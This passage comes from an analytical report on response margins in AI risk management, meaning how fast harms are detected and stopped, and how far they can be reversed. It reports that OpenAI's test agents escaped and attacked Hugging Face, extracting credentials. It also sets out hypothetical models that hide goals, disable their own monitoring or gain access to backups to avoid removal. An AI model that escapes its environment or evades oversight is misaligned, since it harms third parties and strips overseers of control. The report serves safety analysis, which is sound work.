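The rule would have helped Hugging Face much less, because its time limit runs from discovery, when the system surfaces the activity, rather than from onset. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents work the same way. If detection had still taken 11.5 days, cutting the reaction from five and a half hours to one would have raised OpenAI's response margin only from 0.27 to 0.28.

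Monitors have to detect the activity sooner to protect a company in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI believes that its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. Detection would then have taken at most about 52.5 of the 76.5 hours available, and with an hour to react, the margin would have been at least 1.4. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what behavior to look for. Agents that behaved differently might go undetected for longer.

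The times are also weaker commitments than they may appear. The first 30 minutes are a "goal", and the teams "are expected" to carry out the pause. When OpenAI published its report, it was still working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. Without that, a test could run past the hour for as long as the page went unanswered.

Agents like these can also do a lot in an hour. On July 11 the attackers took 7,677 recorded actions, according to noze, or about one every 11 seconds. At that pace they would take about 320 actions in the hour the rule allows. Most of their actions achieved nothing, but they took only 26 minutes to extract and share the first credentials.

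### Faster and slower incidents

Other AI incidents have had different timelines. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users too much and endorse what they said too readily. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Detection and reaction each took about two days.

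Conditions favored a quick response in this case. Millions of people could see the problem in their own conversations, and nobody was trying to hide it. OpenAI ran every copy of the model and had an earlier version to go back to. Even so, the response could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It did not say when the campaign began, so nobody can calculate the detection time from its disclosure. The ten days cover only Anthropic's response, and each victim still had to find and remove the intruders.

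In another case, one person used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, according to the wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Gambit Security, a security company, disclosed the campaign in late February 2026 after recovering materials from the attacker. Some victims may have noticed the attack earlier without managing to stop it, so the seven weeks are the length of the attack rather than a measured detection time.

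The comparison below keeps the two parts of each response separate where the dates allow it.

| Incident | Detection time | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack | Probably 43 hours or more | Probably 14 hours or less |
| OpenAI's response to its agents' escape | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours to begin stopping the runs |
| OpenAI's flattering update | About 2 days | About 2 days |
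| Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign | Unknown | About 10 days |
| Attacks on Mexican government targets | Unknown | Unknown; the campaign lasted about 7 weeks |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because they measure different things and include only harms that somebody detected and made public. Suppose ten harmful incidents begin on January 1. People discover four of them after a week, three after a year, and three never. A researcher who collects published cases in June will find four incidents, each with a detection time of one week, even though the other six go unnoticed for at least a year. Published detection times are therefore likely to be shorter than those for all incidents, and the harms that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing.

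Companies also choose how much to disclose. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and it was hard for OpenAI to stay silent because that company had already announced the break-in. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own research systems, the public might have learned far less.

We also can't tell from these cases how often such incidents happen for a given amount of AI use. The Hugging Face attack involved about 1,200 message-board users among tens of thousands of agents, but that rate comes from one faulty test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. A test without impossible tasks might have produced far fewer rule-breaking agents, or none.

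Even a single incident can contradict an assumption in a safety plan. In July 2026, OpenAI took about nine days to notice that its agents were attacking another company. A developer that assumes it would notice such an attack within a day should be able to explain what it does differently from OpenAI.

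## Which AI harms cannot be undone, and when does the chance to stop them end?

OpenAI was slow to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could still turn them off. Some other AI harms can become irreversible when someone finishes copying a file or when too few trained employees remain to take over from a machine, and months may pass before anyone notices the damage.

### Where the point of no return lies

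The release of an open-weight model becomes irreversible when an outsider first downloads the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

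The chance to stop a harm can end without anyone noticing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai warned on August 14 that its GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and could still have canceled the release during that time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls seeing little public evidence of harm more than a month after the weights came out. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. It isn't clear how much GLM-5.3 contributed, since defenders also use AI to look for flaws. If it did, the chance to withhold the weights had ended almost two months earlier.

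The theft of an AI model can't be undone once the thief has a complete copy. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. A developer that checks its traffic once a day could easily miss the faster theft but should catch the slower one. Once the copy is out, the police might seize the thief's computer, but they couldn't show that no other copy exists.

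People may still have some time to stop a model after it copies itself to outside computers, because it has to run somewhere to do harm. Large models need expensive hardware, and a company that rents out that hardware can switch it off. That time ends when copies are running on machines that nobody can trace or shut down.

If someone uses AI to help make a pathogen, there is one chance to prevent its release and another to contain it afterward. Suppose each infected person infects two others after five days, and health workers can trace at most 100 new cases every five days. Starting from one case, there are 64 new cases on day 30 and 128 on day 35, so tracing alone can no longer contain the outbreak. If the illness looks like flu and a hospital first identifies it on day 40, it is already too late to contain it by tracing alone.

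Loss of control is the hardest harm to assess, because nobody has seen a permanent case. The chance to stop it ends when people can no longer correct the model or shut it down, which may be well before it does anything visibly harmful. Suppose a company lets a model with a hidden goal run the software that monitors its other models. In March, engineers could remove it in an afternoon. By June, it has weakened the monitoring and given itself access to the backups, and engineers can no longer remove it, though everything still seems to be working. Its first openly harmful act comes in December. This example assumes that a model could have such a goal and hide it for months, and nobody can say with much confidence how likely that is.

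Dependence on AI can develop slowly without a hostile model or a criminal. Suppose an ambulance service with 40 dispatchers starts using an AI system to send out its crews. The system works well, so the service doesn't replace the eight dispatchers who leave each year. It needs 24 dispatchers to work without the system, and it has exactly 24 after two years and 16 after three. Training replacements takes a year. If the supplier goes bankrupt in the fifth year, the service will discover that it lost the chance to switch back easily in the third, when ambulances were arriving faster than ever.

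### Impossible to undo, or only too expensive?

No amount of money can reverse some harms, such as a death, while others, such as the loss of trained dispatchers, are too expensive to reverse. Most of the AI cases involve both kinds.

| Event | When the best chance to stop it ends | What people can still do afterward | What prevents a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication or theft of weights | The first outside copy is complete | Protect likely targets | Nobody can find and erase every copy |
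| Escape of a model | Copies run on machines nobody can trace or shut down | Search for the copies and cut off their access | Hidden copies |
| Release of a pathogen | New cases outnumber what tracers can handle | Treat and vaccinate people | Deaths are final, and ending the epidemic is costly |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct the model or shut it down | Unknown | Possibly the model's own resistance |
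| Social dependence | Too few trained people remain to take over | Retrain people and rebuild the old system | Time and money |

Smallpox shows that a harm can be physically reversible but take too long to reverse. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, more than 180 years after the first vaccine, and eradication could not undo the deaths that had already occurred.

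Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but much of the harm is still avoidable. If the model is good at breaking into hospital computers, for example, the copies become much less dangerous if every hospital fixes the flaws the model can find. An analyst who writes only "irreversible" beside the release might overlook the months when those repairs could help most.

Preparation can also make some harms affordable to reverse. The ambulance service could keep 24 dispatchers and have them work without the AI system one day a month. It would give up part of its savings, but it could then switch back at any time. No preparation can reverse a death, so money spent on a fatal hazard has to go into prevention or a faster response. OpenAI's test for "irremediable" harm doesn't distinguish between harms that preparation can make reversible and harms that it can't.

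### How far behind are open-weight models?

Dangerous capabilities have usually appeared first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own servers. A second window therefore opens when a capability appears in a closed model, and it ends when an open-weight model has the same capability. During this window, the developer can still cut off people who misuse the capability, and defenders can prepare for when that is no longer possible. AISI calls this gap a "preparation time".

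The latest estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

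The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, reaching 93, although neither model had changed. Defenders who wanted to prepare for Kimi's level of ability after seeing it in a closed model therefore had 64 days, not 93. For the abilities of the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, the window is still open and nobody knows how long it will last. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but that would help outside defenders only if the developers told them.

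In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of hacking tests into a single index, the Cyber ECI. Barry (October 2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GLM-5.3's score at 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

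This figure also includes the roughly seven weeks that GLM-5.3's weights had been public when Epoch AI published its estimate, so the gap was probably closer to five months when people could first download them.

Other groups tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI compared it with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as a model released four months before it. It was further behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Overall, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

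The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at hacking as a closed model from February and about as capable in general as one from December.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
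| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI found a smaller gap in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of the two latest estimates, so defenders against hackers cannot count on having twice as much time as everyone else. The size of the gap also depends a good deal on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

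It is safer to plan around the shorter estimates. A hospital that counts on a seven-month gap may be three months late if the gap is only four months, while preparing for four months loses little if the gap turns out to be seven.

### Should society use this time to adapt?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare for attacks instead of trying to prevent the capability's spread indefinitely. The argument is based on the fact that matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper, even though training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

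A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. To keep such models out of everyone's hands, a government would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. Toner sees no lasting equivalent for AI misuse.

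*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptation to AI-assisted hacking could mean training power grid operators and building better defensive software. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment to defend against pathogens. Toner also supports lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

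Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. They wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the figure counts flaws found rather than fixed. Still, defenders could do a lot of work before attackers had a comparable tool.

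Repairs also take time to reach users. When the makers of the Firefox browser publish a fix, attackers can study it before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 each, it produced working attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. If a fix reaches users seven days after publication and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users are exposed for five days. Firefox's makers could shorten that period by shipping updates faster, but not by finding more flaws.

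Some critics think the buffer has already run out. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed in June with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. This is an argument against relying on restricted access, and it makes adaptation more urgent. But the claim was slightly early for the most advanced hacking, since GLM-5.3, released two months later, still scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, against 165 for Mythos Preview.

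Lambert makes the opposite objection, that people exaggerated the danger. Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. After Black October, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert's best point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal still has to get people to visit a particular website. But the calm weeks after GLM-5.3's release can't show what would have happened in April, because by August defenders had had almost five months with Mythos.

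The more serious problem is that the buffer may be too short, as Toner acknowledges. Suppose hospitals need one month to learn about a new hacking ability and eight months to replace their vulnerable systems. With a five-month buffer, the response margin is 5/9, or 0.56. If a forecast reached them four months before the closed model appeared, they would finish one month before the open-weight model arrived. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

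Toner is right not to extend the argument to loss of control. The buffer exists because the first model is closed and stays under its developer's control while others prepare, so the buffer is no use if the developer loses control of that model.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists have studied a similar decision since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it will be. People can develop a preserved area later, but they can't easily restore a developed one, so preserving it for now has the extra benefit of letting them act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit "option value", or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's more exact sense. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment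 Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both papers showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often.

For example, suppose releasing an AI model earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, a harm of 150 replaces the second gain. The developer learns whether the model is dangerous at the end of the first period.

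| Choice | First period | Second period, if safe (90%) | Second period, if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good | 10 | 10 | −150 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Release with access that the developer can withdraw | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 9 + 0 = 19 |

Releasing the model permanently has a positive value, so a developer that compared it only with never releasing would go ahead. Waiting is worth more than twice as much, even though it gives up the first gain, because the developer can still keep the model off the market if it turns out to be dangerous. Offering access that the developer can withdraw, for example through its own servers, is better still because it earns money while the developer finds out.

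If the developer expected to learn nothing by waiting, a release in the second period would be worth 9 − 15, or −6. The developer would then never release the model, and waiting would be worth zero. The option value of waiting in this example is therefore 9, all of which comes from what the developer expects to learn.

The figures depend on several assumptions. The developer learns the truth for certain and at no cost, whether or not it has released the model. No harm occurs in the first period, and withdrawing the model is free and prevents all the harm. Gains in both periods count equally, and the developer counts harm to others as its own loss. The last assumption may be the least realistic, since a company keeps the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the damage.

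Permanent release is better than waiting if the harm is small enough or unlikely enough. With a 10% chance of harm, the two options are equally good when the harm is 100. With a harm of 150, they are equally good when the chance is about 6.7%. Permanent release is also better if the developer's tests are poor. If the tests miss a dangerous model with probability *m* and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 9 − 15*m*. This is less than the value of permanent release, 4, when *m* is more than one third.

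Withdrawal can also fail, for example because the developer notices the danger too late or thieves have already copied the weights. If it fails with probability *f*, access that the developer can withdraw is worth 19 − 15*f*. If waiting would have revealed the truth for certain, such access is better than waiting when withdrawal works more than a third of the time.

Competition changes the result the most. Suppose a rival will publish an equally dangerous open-weight model at the start of the second period, whatever the first developer does. If nobody uses the extra time to prepare, waiting is worth 9 − 15, or −6, which is worse than permanent release. If defenders do use it, waiting is better than permanent release only if they reduce the possible harm from 150 to less than 50. If the developer instead gives defenders access it can withdraw, it still gains 10 in the first period, so any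 reduction in harm from their preparations makes this option better than permanent release.

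## Do AI frameworks give too little weight to the time left to act?

A developer's ability to withdraw access to an AI system protects people only if someone notices the danger in time. Few AI standards, laws or policies require a check on whether anyone would notice in time.

The table shows how ten sets of rules treat speed of onset, detection, reaction time and reversibility. "Named" means the text mentions the factor where it covers assessing or responding to risks. "Scored" means the text gives the factor its own value, even if only yes or no. The last column gives the decision that depends on at least one of the factors.

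| Rules | Speed of onset | Detection | Reaction time | Reversibility | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Perhaps, as a "time-related factor" | No | No | No | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | No | None |
| NIST's AI framework | No | Named | Named | No | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | No | No | No | Named | Which uses count as high-risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | No | No | Named | Whether to assess a risk beyond the four compulsory ones |
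| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | No | For reports only | No | When a report is due |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's framework | Scored | No | No | Scored | Whether the company prepares for a danger |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Named | Scored | No | No | Whether OpenAI accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic's policy | No | Named | No | Scored | Which safeguards Anthropic plans |
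| NVIDIA's formula | Scored | Scored | No | In part, as duration | How hazards rank |

Nearly all of these texts mention at least one factor, but only developers' own policies score any. Only NIST mentions response time, meaning how long people take to respond to a failure, and none of the texts score it. The criticism of AI frameworks is therefore fairly narrow: they often mention speed or reversibility but seldom score either, and they almost always leave out response time.

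*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is a partial exception. It sets priorities by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency rises when harm is frequent, spreads quickly or leaves people less time to intervene effectively. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. If urgency is high but each incident has local effects, the priority is a rapid response. If the consequences are also widespread and hard to reverse, developers should assess the risk before deployment and be ready to intervene afterward.

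Timing therefore affects how people should respond to a risk. But urgency combines the time available with how often the harm happens. A common scam that banks have a week to stop could seem as urgent as a rare act of sabotage that engineers have a minute to stop, even though only the sabotage needs an automatic safeguard.

### What outside evaluators look for

SaferAI's rating of 12 developers' policies gives timing little weight, though it sets a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk each counted for a quarter of the total score. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked it.

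The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. The scores cover only the commitments in the policies, not the companies' actual practice. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

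None of the 65 criteria asks how quickly a developer would detect or stop a harm. Three come close:

| Criterion | What it covers | Share of the total score | Range of developers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation procedures | What the developer will do in an incident | 1.6% | 0–75% |
| Evaluation frequency | How often the developer repeats its tests | 1.3% | 0–100% |
| Plans for assurance processes | Whether protections against loss of control will be ready when a model needs them | 1.5% | 0–25% |

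Together they account for about 4% of the total. A developer that went from having no incident plan to having a perfect one would gain less than two points. The criterion on assurance processes is the most relevant, because it measures whether developers estimate when they will need the protections and justify why these will be ready. This is effectively a response margin, though the criterion doesn't use that term. No developer scored above 25% on this criterion.

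However, missing response times may not be the biggest gap in these policies, and developers don't seem to have neglected time in particular. No developer published severity and probability scores for the ways its models could lead to harm, and all 12 scored 0% on expressing their risk tolerance as a product of the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that such policies typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

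*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led by Oxford researchers, surveys the literature on each stage from planning to mitigation. It sorts unsolved problems by whether experts disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organizations fail to apply methods that experts agree on. To keep the scope manageable, it leaves out monitoring and review, where an organization would normally measure its response times, so it can't show whether the field neglects response times.

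One relevant problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is how developers can judge whether their controls work when many of those controls have no long record of use. For example, a company that says its staff can stop a runaway AI agent within an hour may never have had to do so.

### Do other risk assessments rate more than severity and likelihood?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of events is to end in disaster. Assessors rate a harm's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8, but they don't rate time separately. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

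But assessors can build up the likelihood in steps. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that a model has a dangerous capability by the probability that someone misuses it and by the probability that the misuse leads to harm. The chance that responders arrive too late belongs in the last step. Assessors also have to write down their assumptions and how sensitive the estimate is to them, so a reader can see what they expected of the response.

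The final rating can still fail to reflect a large improvement, because each likelihood level covers a wide range. The highest level runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10. If a faster response cut the chance of a disaster from 40% to 15%, the likelihood level would stay the same.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and five risks stayed above 10% with countermeasures.

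Besides severity and likelihood, experts in the survey rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. But Saeri and colleagues describe vulnerability as how exposed and sensitive people or organizations were, which does not include how quickly they could respond. The survey also didn't cover which countermeasures would work. Its ranking shows where experts expect the most harm, which may not be where an extra month of warning would help most.

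### When does a separate factor count the response twice?

Defenders of the two-factor approach can argue that a sound estimate of expected harm needs nothing more. The usual definition of risk, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also uses, depends on the probability of the harm itself, not of the event that might lead to it. If responders stop half of all incidents in time, a competent assessor has already halved the probability of harm:

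expected harm = chance of onset × chance that the response fails × size of the harm

Suppose an AI company compares two dangers that could each cost it $100 million. Each year there is a 20% chance that criminals will hijack its AI agents, but its staff would stop half of these attacks before they did any damage. There is a 6% chance that thieves will copy its newest model, which nobody could undo.

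| | Hijacked agents | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of onset | 20% | 6% |
| Chance that the response fails | 50% | 100% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $6 million |
| Result if the company counts the response again | 5 | 6 |

The hijacking does more expected damage, but counting the weak response twice would rank the theft first, and the company would then spend money on the smaller problem.

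A separate factor is legitimate if the likelihood rating covers only the onset. The company could rate the hijacking at 20% and then multiply once by the 50% chance that its staff fail. Double counting is even less of a danger in most frontier safety policies, because their thresholds depend on what a model can do and make no allowance for a response.

Assessors can also count reversibility twice, by rating a permanent injury as more severe than a temporary one and then adding a separate score for irreversibility. *AURA-Eval*, which rates the actions of AI agents, limits this overlap by rating reversibility and scale separately from harm intensity, which it defines as the harm an action does directly, whatever the surrounding conditions. For example, leaking the same passwords to one person or to a thousand has the same intensity but a different scale.

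### When does a single estimate hide an untested assumption?

The double-counting objection works only if somebody estimated the chance that the response would fail. The company's $10 million figure for hijacked agents depends on its staff stopping half of the attacks. If they stopped only one in ten, the expected loss would be $18 million. A director who saw only "10% a year" on a risk matrix could not know this.

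Assessors often assume that a response will succeed. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize a common assumption that harms from AI will be rare and obvious, and that developers can patch them once they appear. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) similarly argues that a person who merely approves an AI system's decisions, under time pressure or without a clear view of what is happening, may not have real control. An assessor who lowers a likelihood because "a human is in the loop" could be counting on a response that will not happen.

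Even a measured success rate can mislead if the response fails in the worst cases. Suppose a company has 100 incidents with its AI agents. In 90 of them, an agent makes a mistake that would cost $1 million, and staff stop 80 of these in time. In the other ten, an agent has switched off its own monitoring and does $10 million of damage before anyone notices. An assessor might apply the 80% success rate to the total possible loss of $190 million and expect to lose $38 million, but the actual loss is $110 million.

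Expected harm is still the right measure here, but the assessor has to estimate the response separately for ordinary mistakes and for agents that try to avoid detection. The best approach is to write the assumed detection and reaction times beside the likelihood and use them only once in the calculation. Reviewers can then challenge the times, and the company doesn't have to add another score.

### Do safeguards before release make reaction time irrelevant?

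Developers can also argue that requiring safeguards before release already assumes nobody will respond in time. British nuclear regulators take a similar approach when they don't rely on operators to act in the first half hour of an accident. If a model is too well protected to do harm, or never leaves the company, it matters much less how quickly anyone could stop it. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so there is no recall speed to measure.

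For models that stay on a developer's own servers, however, some safeguards depend on a quick reaction. Monitoring, for example, helps only if someone acts on what it finds. According to Stelling and colleagues, monitoring how people use the model is one of three targets that OpenAI's policy sets for safeguards against misuse, along with resisting attempts to get around the model's restrictions and limiting access to trusted users.

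Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a criminal who needs 50 answers sends 1,000 requests a day. About ten get through each day, so the developer has about five days to notice and close the account. A daily review would leave plenty of time, but a weekly one could come too late. How well the filter works as a safeguard therefore depends on how often the company reviews accounts.

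A policy based on the assumption that reaction will fail also needs strong evidence that prevention will work. SaferAI rated 12 developers, and none scored above 25% for showing that their safeguards against misuse were good enough to meet their own thresholds, or above 50% for a commitment to halt development when safeguards fell short. Safeguards required only for release don't protect against a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

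### Would another factor only add guesswork?

Adding a score for time-to-respond could make a risk matrix look more scientific but less accurate, because estimates of AI risk are already rough. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters, and their panel disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If estimates of probability and severity could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of nine. Multiplying by a third factor that was just as uncertain would raise the possible error to a factor of 27.

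This is a good reason not to multiply another guess into the total, but a weaker reason not to compare the times, because the comparison often doesn't have to be precise. OpenAI's response margin for protecting Hugging Face was 0.27. If the window had been twice as long, the margin would have been 0.54, and the response would still have come too late. If the margin had been 1.1, a similar error could have changed whether the response came in time. For permanent loss of control, nobody knows how long the window would be, so any exact margin would be mostly made up.

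### A verdict on each kind of instrument

The general standards are only mildly at fault. ISO 31000 has to work for all kinds of organizations, not just AI companies, and a definition of risk based on the probability of harm can take the response into account. But an organization can follow the standards without ever writing down how quickly it expects to act. NIST's framework only needs to connect its response times to an organization's priorities.

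The AI Act gives reversibility a reasonable role in Article 7, because the Commission is deciding about whole categories of use under that article and couldn't measure a response time for every system. Article 14's rules on human oversight don't include any time limit, which is a more serious omission.

The criticism is most convincing against the EU Code of Practice, which mentions speed but lets developers leave it out of their risk estimates. The Code could correct this without adding a new factor by requiring developers to state the detection and reaction times each probability is based on.

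It would be unfair to fault the American state laws for failing to limit response times, since their deadlines are for reports.

Developers' safety policies give time-to-respond too little weight once a model is in use, whether by customers or only by the company's own staff. This criticism applies less to release decisions, because delaying a model is usually safer than relying on a fast reaction. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause suspicious activity within an hour of an alert is an improvement, but a rating like SaferAI's would not count it because the rule appears in an incident report instead of a safety policy.

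NVIDIA gives speed and detectability plenty of weight, but its formula still needs a reaction time.

Wisakanto and colleagues' proposed method doesn't need a third factor, as long as assessors include the response when they estimate likelihood. The expert survey wasn't designed to measure response times, so governments shouldn't use its ranking alone to decide where faster detection would do the most good. SaferAI could easily add a useful criterion for how quickly a developer can detect and stop a harm, which would give developers a reason to publish those times.

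## How could time-to-respond be scored?

Most AI rules leave out response time, but an organization could add it to a risk assessment in several ways. It could give the response one or more ranks, as failure mode analysis does for detection. It could divide the time a response takes by the time available. Or it could estimate the probability that the response comes in time and use that to calculate the expected harm. Estimating a probability takes the most work, but a simple rule for ordinary risk matrices can approximate the result.

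### Ranking how well people could intervene

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that affect whether operators can step in before an AI malfunction becomes an accident. Time delay is roughly how long the AI system's output takes to have a significant effect, such as seconds or days. Observability is how well people can see what is happening inside the system, from 0 (a complete black box) to 5. Human attention is how often someone checks on the system. Correctability is how easily an operator can manage an incident, from 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial).

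Williams and Yampolskiy rate a robot vacuum cleaner, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post hate speech, and the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*:

| | Roomba vacuum cleaner | Tay chatbot | HAL 9000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Seconds | Seconds | Milliseconds |
| Observability | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human attention | Intermittent, weeks apart | Minutes | Intermittent, weeks apart |
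| Correctability | 5 | 2 | 0 |

They turn the four factors into rules for what to do, rather than combining them into one score. If the time delay is very short and observability or attention is poor, the system needs extra monitoring, unless its effects are trivial. If correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, it needs a backup that doesn't use AI. For Tay, they recommend that a person check each post before it goes out.

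These rules avoid multiplying ranks as if they were measured quantities. They also keep two of the factors in units of time, so a reader can see that Tay posted within seconds while people checked on it only every few minutes.

The other two ratings are harder to reproduce. Tay gets only 2 for correctability, although Microsoft could switch it off with no practical downside, and Williams and Yampolskiy define such a system as highly correctable. The low rating makes more sense if it refers to posts that people had already read, but then it measures reversibility. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear how NVIDIA scores each component of its formula.

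### Scales for what an AI agent does

Several recent scales rate single actions by AI agents instead of whole systems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | Can anyone undo the action? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify someone |
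| R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the previous state, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

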